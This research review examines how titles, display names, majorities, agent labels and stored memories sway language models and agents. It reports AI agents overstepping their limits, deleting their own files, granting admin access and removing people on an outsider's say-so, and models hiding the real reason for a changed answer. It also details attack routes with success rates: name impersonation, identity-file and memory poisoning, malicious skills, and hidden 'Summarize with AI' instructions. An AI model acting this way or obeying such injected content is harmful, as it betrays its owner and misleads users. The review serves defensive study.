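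Frontier models may also recognise that they are being tested, which was less of a problem with older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated. A list of numbered participants who all give the same wrong letter resembles one of the best-known experiments in psychology. A model that recognises the resemblance might resist the cue in the test but follow it in a company's message thread, where nothing suggests a test.

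## Whether an outsider can place the cue and change what an agent does

A model's deference to experts becomes a security problem when an attacker can pass for an expert. In most of the experiments so far, researchers could give any speaker any title, but an outsider can write to only some parts of an agent's input.

| Route | Who can write to it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | Anyone who shares a channel with it or has its email address | An account |
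| Display name | The holder of the account | Changing a setting |
| Stored profile or memory | The owner and the agent itself | Getting the agent to save the text, or access to the owner's files |
| Description of another agent | Whoever publishes that agent, or the developer who lists it | Registering an agent in an open directory, or breaking into the developer's configuration |
| Web page | Its owner, and visitors where the page accepts comments | Getting the agent or its user to open the page |

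The routes also differ in how much text they hold. A message or web page has room for an argument or a planted command, but the results on repeated text suggest that an attacker might do just as well there by stating a bare answer. A display name or model label holds only a few words about who is speaking, so a social cue is all the attacker can write there.

### Taking the owner's name

In a live test, an attacker could take over an agent just by copying a name, but only in a new conversation. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate agents that had memory, files, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant.

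A researcher who did not own the agent asked it for sensitive information, and it refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to the owner's and tried again in the same channel. This failed because the agent checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the name changes. The researcher next opened a new private channel under the copied name. The agent had no record there of the earlier exchange and took the name as genuine. It then deleted its own stored files and gave the researcher administrative access.

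The attack required only the ability to send a private message. It shows that the weakness existed in one agent, which ran on the open model Kimi K2.5, but it is little evidence of how common the weakness is. The test also had no control in which the researcher made the same requests in a new private channel under their own name. Elsewhere in the study, agents complied with people who did not claim to be the owner, so the copied name may have mattered less than it seems.

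An agent is supposed to obey its owner, so this was a failure to check identity, not a misjudgment about whom to believe. On Discord, a simple fix is to put the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. Shapira and colleagues point out that this becomes harder when an agent works across several services that share no stable ID.

In another case, a researcher persuaded the same agent to adopt rules for its Discord server and keep a link to them in its memory. The rules were in an online document that the researcher could still edit. After the researcher added new rules, the agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the server and shared the document with other agents. The link in the agent's memory had given an outsider's document lasting authority.

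### Changing the stored profile

OpenClaw keeps a profile of its owner in a file that the model reads at the start of every session. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested what happens when someone alters this and similar files. They gave OpenClaw access to a real email account, a payment service in test mode and a computer's files, and defined 12 harmful outcomes, such as sending medical records to a stranger or refunding every recent payment.

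In most attacks, a first message got the agent to save false information, such as an attacker's address among the owner's approved contacts, and an ordinary-looking request in a later session relied on it. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of tampering as changing whom the agent trusts, because the agent still recognises that the data is sensitive but believes the owner has approved the recipient.

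They compared it with attacks through skills, which are add-ons containing a written description and sometimes a program. The table shows how often the agent carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

| Model | No tampering | Altered identity files | Planted text in a skill's description | Hidden program in a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
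| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% | 3.3% | 100.0% |

Altered identity files worked more often than planted text on all four models, and the relative gap was widest where planted text worked least. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never followed the planted text but acted on altered files a third of the time. This gives some support to the idea that false trust becomes more attractive to attackers as models learn to resist planted commands. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false trust, because the identity files also hold the agent's personality and operating rules, and not every alteration concerned trust. Hidden programs worked most often because they run without the model reading them first, so an attacker who can get one installed has little need for a social cue. GPT-5.4 did sometimes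 read them and refuse, though.

The rise from the first column to the second may also overstate the effect of trust. In one scenario, the request is to copy credentials to "my backup location". An agent with no such location on file would have to ask where it is, and Wang and colleagues count any request for missing information as a successful defence. The false entry supplies an address as well as a reason to trust it, so part of the rise may occur because the agent no longer needs to ask.

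It's less clear that a stranger could make these changes. The agents accepted between 65% and 96% of attempted changes to identity files, but the researchers sent them through Telegram, the messaging app the agents took instructions from. Someone who can already write there has much of the access an attacker would want. A sentence in a stranger's email might succeed much less often.

Wang and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. With this instruction, agents accepted an average of 5% of malicious changes, down from 87%, but they also accepted only 0.5% to 13.2% of legitimate changes, depending on the model, down from 100%. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off between resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones. Having the agent go through a checklist before acting worked better against false trust.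 With the checklist, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 9.2% of attacks on its identity files, down from 85.4%.

### Labels in a team of agents

When an orchestrator assigns work, it is usually given a short description of each available subagent before any of them has acted. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark that tests whether those descriptions determine which subagent gets to act.

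Each task gives an orchestrator four subagents and a job that contains a trap, such as a disk-cleaning tool that deletes too much or a web page with a planted command. One subagent has a private goal to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or gain control of important work. The other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so any harm has to come through a subagent it chose. The orchestrator sees a label for each subagent that gives its model, its tier (top or cheaper) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. Some tasks show true labels, some swap them and some hide them.

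Mao and colleagues ran 1,890 tasks, consisting of 63 versions of each of 30 scenarios, on 16 systems and obtained 27,826 valid runs. The systems combined eight orchestrator models with up to three harnesses, the programs through which a model calls tools and subagents.

When another subagent had contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one's response in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. Under the OpenCode harness, the rate ranged from 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Kimi K2.6.

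This figure measures how often orchestrators stick with a bad source for any reason. It does not isolate the effect of labels, because it pools runs with true, swapped and hidden labels. The labels were hidden in the run that Mao and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. They list only 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, which is under 3% of the total and fewer than 50 per system on average. Rates for single systems, including the 100%, may therefore rest on few cases.

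The comparisons between true and altered labels bear more directly on social cues. They cover the eight orchestrators under OpenCode.

| What changed | Outcome | True labels | Altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | Risky response governed what was executed | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model | Risky subagent received work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
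| Model | Orchestrator adopted the risky response | 56.2% | 70.8% |
| Tier | Orchestrator called the risky subagent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier | Risky response governed what was executed | 14.6% | 18.5% |

Reversing the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator heard from the risky subagent, but it raised that subagent's control over execution by only 7 points. Reversing the tiers also had a large effect on which subagent went first, but only a 4-point effect on execution. Labels seem to affect which subagent the orchestrator hears from much more than whose advice it carries out.

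Even these gaps may not be due to the labels alone. TrustFork has seven label settings, three private goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult. Each scenario has 63 versions, one for each combination, so each combination comes with one fixed set of subagent models. Two label settings can therefore also differ in the models behind the labels. In the side-by-side examples that Mao and colleagues give, the set of models changes along with the label. The risky subagent's place in the list can change too. In one example, it is subagent D under true labels, where the orchestrator never calls it, and subagent A under altered ones. An orchestrator that tends to start at the top of a list would call A more often whatever its label. Every system ran the same tasks, so agreement between systems doesn't rule out these explanations. A cleaner test would change only the labels within a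 single task.

Another of the benchmark's measures suggests that labels matter little in the strongest systems. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each run from 0 to 100 on how far the orchestrator gave a subagent work or authority that the evidence didn't support. Under OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.5 and Kimi K3 averaged 1.8, compared with 17.0 for GLM-4.7 and 18.9 for Minimax-M2.5. On a sample of 96 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the risky subagent had kept control after a contradiction.

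Consulting more subagents was of limited help. When the orchestrator had to consult all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Timing seems to be one reason. With all four consulted, the danger spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it corrected course after it. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

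The attacker in TrustFork also needs considerable access. In a company's own coding tool, the developer writes the list of subagents, and an outsider would have to break in to change a label. Open directories, where agents publish their own descriptions, are more exposed. Mao and colleagues cite earlier research in which forged descriptions changed an orchestrator's choice. But a false label does no harm by itself. In the benchmark, the falsely labeled subagent also had a harmful goal in its instructions, so an attacker would have to supply a hostile agent or corrupt an honest one.

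#### Hiding labels, certifying them or checking the work

Mao and colleagues tested three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The first replaced every label with a neutral letter. The second verified which model was behind each subagent and showed the orchestrator the result. The third required a fresh check of the evidence before any action that changed files. The table gives the average harm remaining at the end of a run, on a scale from 0 to 100.

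| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels certified | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before each action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that hiding labels helps most consistently. It improved 20 of 24 comparisons (eight measures in each of three harnesses), and orchestrators overlooked risks less often in all three harnesses. However, the harm left at the end rose slightly in two of them. The score for unsupported authority fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 points because it was already near 5. If labels had little influence on this orchestrator to begin with, hiding them could not help much. Minimax-M2.5 scored far higher on that measure, so testing the defence on it would be more informative.

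Certified labels left more harm in every harness, although the increase under OpenClaw was negligible. This fits the earlier argument that authentication can't show whether a genuine source deserves belief. The certificate correctly stated which model was running, but not that its instructions contained a harmful goal. Some proposals for verified agent identity allow for this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can register valid identities at negligible cost, so its scheme also monitors each agent's behaviour and ties its actions to a responsible person.

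### Controlling several of the voices

An attacker who can't forge a title may still be able to add participants. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent makes a final decision after reading answers and short reasons from five peers. The researchers instructed anywhere from zero to all five peers to argue for the same wrong answer, while the others tried to answer correctly.

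The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy in two of the tests. In one, GPT-4o answered science, mathematics and engineering questions with ten options. In the other, the reasoning model o4-mini answered questions about short passages describing people of different races, where the right answer was that the passage didn't contain enough information.

| Hostile peers among five | GPT-4o, science questions | o4-mini, unclear passages |
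|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 27.8% |

One hostile agent among five had almost no effect on o4-mini and a small effect on GPT-4o. A hostile majority of three lowered o4-mini's score by about 32 points. Adding two more hostile agents may cost an attacker nothing on a platform where accounts are free, but in a company's own team of agents, the attacker would have to compromise most of the team.

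The prompt also pushed the deciding agent towards the majority. It included instructions to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain the choice. An agent that sides with three peers out of five is therefore partly following its developer's instruction, which the developer could change.

The rest of the study covers how the hostile peers argued. Ko and colleagues call one factor "perceived expertise", but they tested it without titles or credentials, by having a stronger or weaker model write the false reasons. Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.9% on exam questions against three hostile peers running the same model, and 22.6% when the larger Qwen2.5-14B wrote their arguments. This shows that better-written arguments persuade more, which is a different effect from that of a social cue. An attacker can still use it, because having a strong model write the messages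 costs very little.

Expanding a single hostile peer's reason from one sentence to three paragraphs also lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy, by about 10 points on passages that clearly stated the answer and hardly at all on unclear ones. Longer reasons contain more arguments and repeat the answer more often, so length itself may not have persuaded the model.

In the only writing style that is a social cue, hostile peers presented themselves as experienced and trustworthy experts. Three such peers lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on exam questions more than three who argued neutrally, but so did peers who stressed logic and evidence. Neither style clearly helped the attackers against Qwen2.5-7B, where the majority alone had already caused the drop in accuracy. All the models in the study are now old, and the newest, o4-mini, was tested only for the effect of the number of hostile peers.

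#### A stubborn minority

A hostile minority may gain influence over time as agents pass its choices on to one another. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B each chose whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five meetings. After a period without hostile agents, the researchers replaced some of the copies with agents that always dismissed the alert.

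The influence of this minority can be worked out in advance. If *k* of the 12 agents are hostile and the honest ones dismiss with probability *m*, the share of dismissals that an agent meets is roughly

((12 − k) × m + k) ÷ 12

Using data from the peaceful period, the researchers measured how likely an honest agent was to dismiss after remembering zero to five dismissals. They then looked for a self-sustaining rate *m*, meaning that honest agents who see dismissals at that rate go on to dismiss at the same rate. For two, four and five hostile agents, this method predicted rates of 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%. The measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%.

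Each extra hostile agent therefore added less than 3 points, on an alert that was already borderline. When Magistrali and Shani replaced six hostile agents with honest ones after 5 or 30 rounds, dismissals returned close to their old level, so an attacker would have to stay in the group to keep the effect.

Showing the honest agents one another's reasons helped in one of two tests. On a second borderline alert, three hostile agents raised the dismissal rate by 21 points when agents could see only each other's choices, and lowered it by 2 points when they could also see the honest agents' reasons. On the first alert, visible reasons reduced the attackers' added effect but made the honest agents dismiss more often even without an attack.

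The prompt rewarded agents for matching their partner, so conforming was part of their task. In the test with three hostile agents, the hostile agents also had the title "Senior alert-triage expert", while the honest ones were presented as peer analysts. Magistrali and Shani did not run that test without the title, so the title's effect is unknown.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

The harm in all of these studies happened on the researchers' own accounts and machines. Outside these studies, companies appear to be trying to make other people's assistants trust them. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary but also contains a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source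 or to recommend it first.

Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Its security team examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic, according to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication on search marketing. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes free tools that generate the links and that their makers market as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". It says running a campaign takes little more than installing a website plugin.

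This technique combines a social cue with an ordinary planted command. The command stores a false reputation in the assistant's memory, where it could affect recommendations long after the visitor has closed the page. The technique also gets around part of the instruction hierarchy, because the click turns text from a company's website into a message from the user, whom the assistant is meant to obey.

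Microsoft's figures count attempts. They don't measure how many assistants saved the instruction or how often a saved instruction changed what someone bought. In the experiments with OpenClaw, agents accepted most false entries that reached them as messages, so it is plausible that some assistants saved the instruction. But those agents could edit their own files freely, and a consumer assistant may have stricter limits on what it saves.

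Attackers also use routes that don't depend on trust. Wang and colleagues cite two security companies that found malicious skills on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for OpenClaw. In the team's tests, hidden programs succeeded almost every time on three of four models, so an attacker who can persuade people to install a skill has a more reliable method than a false reputation. The companies behind the summary buttons, however, wanted assistants to keep working normally and to favour them when a customer asked for advice, which a program that steals or deletes files can't achieve.

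## What this means for people who rely on an assistant

The companies behind the summary buttons wanted to reach people who ask an assistant what to buy. They see one reply, and rarely the text that shaped it. Social cues also enter conversations when nobody is attacking, because people ask assistants to settle arguments, judge a friend's advice or summarise what reviewers think, and many assistants keep notes about the person asking.

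### Judging a claim or judging a speaker

A model may reject a claim presented as a bare statement but accept the same claim when a speaker makes it. *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 3,244 items from nine sets of questions and a collection of Reddit disputes. In one version, the prompt stated an answer and asked, "Is this statement correct?" In the other, one speaker asked the question, a second speaker gave the same answer, and the prompt asked whether the second speaker was correct. Each item appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

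They scored each model on how its accuracy changed between the statement version and the speaker version:

deference score = (change in accuracy on right speakers) − (change in accuracy on wrong speakers)

In the paper's example, a model accepts 60% of true statements and rejects 80% of false ones, for an average accuracy of 70%. When speakers make the same claims, it accepts 75% of the true ones and rejects 65% of the false ones. Average accuracy is still 70%, but the score, which is the change in accuracy on true claims minus the change on false ones, is 15 − (−15) = +30. The model is 15 points more likely to agree, whether the speaker is right or wrong. The score is always twice the average rise in agreement, so half the score is easier to interpret.

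| Model | Accuracy on statements | Accuracy on speakers | Deference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 67.6% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.6% | 62.6% | +9.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62.4% | 61.4% | +29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 59.2% | +33.8 |

Accuracy fell by at most 2 points, even in the two models that agreed with speakers about 15 to 17 points more often than with statements. GPT-4o scored near zero overall, but it shifted in opposite directions on two topics. It scored −53 on graduate-level science, where it agreed with speakers about 26 points less often than with statements, and +58 on the Reddit disputes, where it agreed with speakers about 29 points more often.

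The disputes come from a forum where people post private conversations and ask whether they are overreacting. Rabbani and colleagues took the most popular reply as the verdict on the person who posted, then reversed it to get a verdict on the other person. This is an unreliable way to decide who was right, but a mistaken verdict only swaps the "right" and "wrong" versions of an item, so the score, which is the total rise in agreement, stays the same.

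The question sets have a different weakness because their two versions aren't quite equivalent. The statement version presents a claim as "the correct answer" to a question. One model rejected "digging" as the correct answer to what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, because it was too simple, but accepted it from a speaker, where it is a reasonable casual reply. Some of the shift on these questions may therefore reflect a stricter standard for statements. The disputes don't use the phrase "the correct answer", and every model had its highest score on them.

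Rabbani and colleagues tested which speaker traits matter by changing only the speakers' labels. In their test of GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, the score with plain "Speaker" labels was +28. Names that suggested a different gender or ethnicity moved the score by about 5 points at most. Labelling the second speaker "User" raised it by 1.5 points, and labelling it "LLM" lowered it by 16.2. The 17.7-point difference between these two labels amounts to about 9 points of agreement.

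Rabbani and colleagues describe this as a swing from deference to scepticism, but the score for the "LLM" speaker was still about +12. GPT-4o-mini agreed with another AI less than with a person, but still more than with a bare statement. The difference in wording between statements and speakers can't explain the gap between the two speaker labels, because both are compared with the same baseline. However, the result comes from one small model and one set of questions.

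Attempts to fix the problem in Qwen2.5-7B showed the same trade-off as the work on peers. A prompt urging honesty cut the model's score on the nine question sets from +33.8 to +10.4, but it didn't improve accuracy and made the model too sceptical on three of the sets. Fine-tuning the model to give consistent verdicts lowered the score to +9.7 and raised accuracy by 22 points. But the fine-tuned model was also too sceptical on three sets, and it agreed with everyone in the Reddit disputes.

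### What the assistant knows about the person asking

Models also respond to cues about their own user. In an informal experiment posted online, the experimenter altered the internal activity of Llama-2-13b-chat, an old open model, so that it represented the user as educated or uneducated. After the model had correctly solved a grade-school maths problem, the user insisted on a wrong answer. Over 1,000 problems, the model gave in 62% of the time without the alteration, 97% when the user was represented as educated and 39% when the user was represented as uneducated. In a follow-up where the model was wrong and the user was right, users represented as uneducated had more trouble getting the model to accept the correction.

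Deferring to an educated user can be sensible when a question is hard to check. In this experiment, the question was simple arithmetic and the user gave no argument. It is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a model's impression of a user can affect whether the model defers to them, even when the user doesn't claim expertise.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the effect using two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 US college students. They had five models answer ten requests for personal advice. Each request described a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault, and ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context, and the change in percentage points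 when the model also saw a student's conversations or a short memory profile made from them.

| Model | No context | With the conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

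In three of the models, the memory profile had a much larger effect than the conversations, although it contained less information. It came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the details about the student. Personal details don't fully explain the effect of the conversations either, since synthetic conversations with no details about any user raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

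The students' gender and political views made no significant difference to the advice, though a study of 38 people could easily miss a small effect. But in a separate test, in which two models explained policies, the explanations moved closer to a student's political views when the model could infer them accurately from the conversations.

#### Tests of stored memories

Newer models also defer to stored notes about a user. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of memories that included the user's beliefs, identity or claimed expertise, then asked a question that called for an objective answer. The median model deferred to the memories on 97.8% of the test items. GPT-5.2 deferred least often, on 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 deferred on 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on 100%. Memories of claimed expertise had about as much influence as memories of a stated belief.

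Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these figures don't estimate how often memory distorts everyday answers. They also generated three replies to each item and counted the item as a failure if any reply was bad. GPT-5.2's 59% therefore means that between 26% and 59% of its individual replies failed. Still, switching the memories off reduced failures substantially, so the memories caused many of them.

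In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), Xiang, Chen and colleagues placed a user's remembered false belief before a neutral factual question. For example, a user remembered learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its replies that followed the false belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

A memory like this includes an answer as well as whose belief it is. The comparison has no version that gives the same false claim without attributing it to a user, so the claim alone might explain the fall. Whichever explanation is right, the result is just as bad for the person asking, because the assistant can repeat a mistake from an old conversation as its own answer.

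Filtering the memories can reduce deference, but it can also make models worse at using helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories that closely resembled the question, the average rate of failures from deference fell from 88% to 14%, but models failed to properly use helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Having another language model select the memories left deference almost unchanged.

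### Why the user may not notice

An answer that has changed under social influence may look as confident as any other. In Hu and Qu's experiments, models that abandoned a right answer gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, and the probability exceeded 0.9 in 77.1% of cases. Before the models saw the inserted lines, they gave the option those lines asserted an average probability of 0.06 and the right answer 0.90.

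Users don't see these probabilities, and a chatbot's tone may not reflect them. A developer who flagged only low-confidence answers would miss most of the changed ones. The model's confidence before the change was also a poor warning. Given one answer that changed and one that didn't, a developer using that confidence to pick the changed one would typically be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

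Asking the models to explain themselves didn't help much either. Hu and Qu asked for a justification after each change and had GPT-4o-mini classify 3,578 of them. When the inserted lines had no speaker, 95.0% of the justifications gave reasons about the subject matter, and only 1.4% honestly described a reconsideration. When the lines came from an expert panel, 76.4% still discussed only the subject matter, and 22.5% appealed to people or a consensus. Hu and Qu class these appeals as "invented", but some may refer to the panel in the prompt and so reveal the cue. Hu and Qu treat this analysis as exploratory, and the six models were small.

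Other evidence on disclosure is mixed. Rabbani and colleagues examined 1,911 cases in which a model rejected a statement but agreed with a speaker who said the same thing. In 9.9% of these cases, the model's reasoning showed it accepting the claim simply because the speaker had made it. In 26.9%, the model defended the speaker's feelings or the reasonableness of the situation, with phrases such as "valid concern". In 29.7%, its reasoning contradicted what it had said about the bare statement. A user who asks only once has no way to discover this contradiction.

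Kim and Flanigan, by contrast, found that models which gave in on moral questions usually included the experts' or majority's view in their argument. Their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, while Hu and Qu asked for a justification afterwards. That may explain some of the difference, since reasoning written beforehand can be part of how the model reaches its answer. The models also had less subject matter to cite on the moral questions. Either way, a mention of an expert in the explanation is a useful warning, but its absence is only weak evidence that the expert had no influence.

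### What an audit can miss

Some social influence appears only in whom a model chooses to favour. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (2026), Lee simulated societies of 20 agents, using six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The agents belonged to two meaningless groups, Kappa and Tilon. At each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and chose how to treat it, for example with a compliment, an offer to cooperate, a neutral response or criticism. Each agent kept a trust score from 0 to 1 for every other agent, and these actions raised or lowered the score.

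Agents trusted both groups about equally when group labels were hidden, but ended up trusting their own group more when labels were visible. The difference ranged from 0.014 in the least affected model to 0.100 in the most affected, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B agents complimented and cooperated with their own group more, and gave more neutral responses to the other group. Criticism and gossip didn't increase in any of the six models.

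An auditor who counted hostile actions would therefore have found nothing wrong. Lee calls the bias invisible to standard audits of action logs, and this is true if the audits ignore who received each action. An auditor could easily find the bias in a log that recorded each recipient and their group. The agents' stated reasons would also have helped somewhat, because they named a group in 6.9% to 30.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most about 1% when labels were hidden.

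The size of the bias depends heavily on the setup. Lee's simulation showed agents their trust scores at every turn, so small preferences could build on themselves, and agents gave up nothing by taking most of the friendly actions. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that a large apparent group effect in its own experiment came mainly from a task in which agents could give away points without losing any themselves. Lee's results partly fit this. When agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten turns, average bias was lower in all six models. But limiting those actions also limits how fast trust can grow, which may explain part of the reduction.

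When someone asks an assistant to summarise a discussion, the equivalent risk is that the summary is polite about everyone but gives some people's views less space. None of these studies tested summaries, so this is an inference from how the agents behaved.

A model can also leave out someone's information entirely. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which models judge how far to trust a reporter, and only the reporter's description changes. It distinguishes whether a model assesses a report at all from how much the model then trusts it. Auditors often drop refusals from their data, so they miss the reports that a model declined to assess. This qualifies the finding in *DialDefer* that names suggesting gender or ethnicity barely matter, because a test that scores only "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts can't detect a difference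 in whose claims a model is willing to judge.

### What users can do

The simplest precaution is to ask for the assistant's view before mentioning anyone else's. This gives the user an answer that the other opinions can't have influenced. It doesn't protect later answers, since the models in Hu and Qu's experiments often gave up correct first answers that were still in the conversation, so the user has to keep the first answer and compare it with the second. If they differ, the user can check whether a new fact or argument justifies the change. Researchers have used before-and-after comparisons to measure influence, but the studies described here don't test whether they help users make better decisions.

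A similar comparison works for names and titles. Suppose a homeowner has a surveyor's and a neighbour's opinions about a damp wall. The homeowner can paste both into a new chat as "opinion A" and "opinion B", then start another chat and include the titles. A third chat with the titles swapped is even more informative, because it is a small version of the redirection test. If the assistant favours whichever opinion is labelled "surveyor", its recommendation depends on the title. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a surveyor probably knows more about damp, but the homeowner now knows what the advice is based on. Answers vary between chats, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

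When Rabbani and colleagues replaced the speakers' labels with "AI Agent", Qwen2.5-7B's deference score fell by about 10 points, but its accuracy did not improve. Asking about a claim instead of a person also made little difference to average accuracy. It makes more sense to ask both ways and treat a disagreement as a sign that the answer is unreliable, though this is an inference from the study's results.

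Several sources that agree may all be repeating one of them. Hu and Qu found that one unattributed line could influence a model more than several named speakers, so an assistant's statement that "most reviewers recommend X" may reflect a single claim that it encountered many times. A user can ask what each source relied on and open a few to check. The danger is well tested in small models, but the research covered here doesn't test whether an assistant can trace its sources well enough to answer that question.

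The evidence for turning memory off is stronger. Failures fell when Pulipaka and colleagues disabled it, and three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested were less sycophantic without a memory profile. Both teams built their own versions of memory, so the effect in a commercial app could be larger or smaller. Memory is useful for a recipe or a travel plan, which depends on the user's preferences, but less useful when someone wants to know whether a claim is true or who was at fault in an argument.

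### What developers can measure

Developers can run these comparisons at a scale that users can't. Average accuracy is a poor guide, because the models in *DialDefer* became much more agreeable while their accuracy barely changed. A better test measures the redirection effect of swapping labels, using both right and wrong answers. It should also include a version with no speaker, as Hu and Qu recommend. Researchers have shown that both measurements work. Recording refusals, omissions and the recipient of each action would be a sensible extension.

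Jain and colleagues propose, but did not test, having chatbots show users which stored details they used in each reply. This display would be more reliable if it came from the software's record of which memories it inserted into the prompt, because a model's own account might leave out the one that mattered. Even an accurate list would show only what the model had read, so the user would still have to find out what changed the answer.

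Training may reduce the problem. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the evidence in the prompt, holding a consistent position, avoiding needless agreement and getting the facts right. On an existing test of sycophancy, the models' tendency to follow an answer suggested in the prompt fell by up to 17 points, although the training had not included that kind of pressure. The test concerns agreement with users, so a developer would still need to compare labels directly to learn whether the same training makes a model less likely to choose the surveyor's opinion because of the job title alone.
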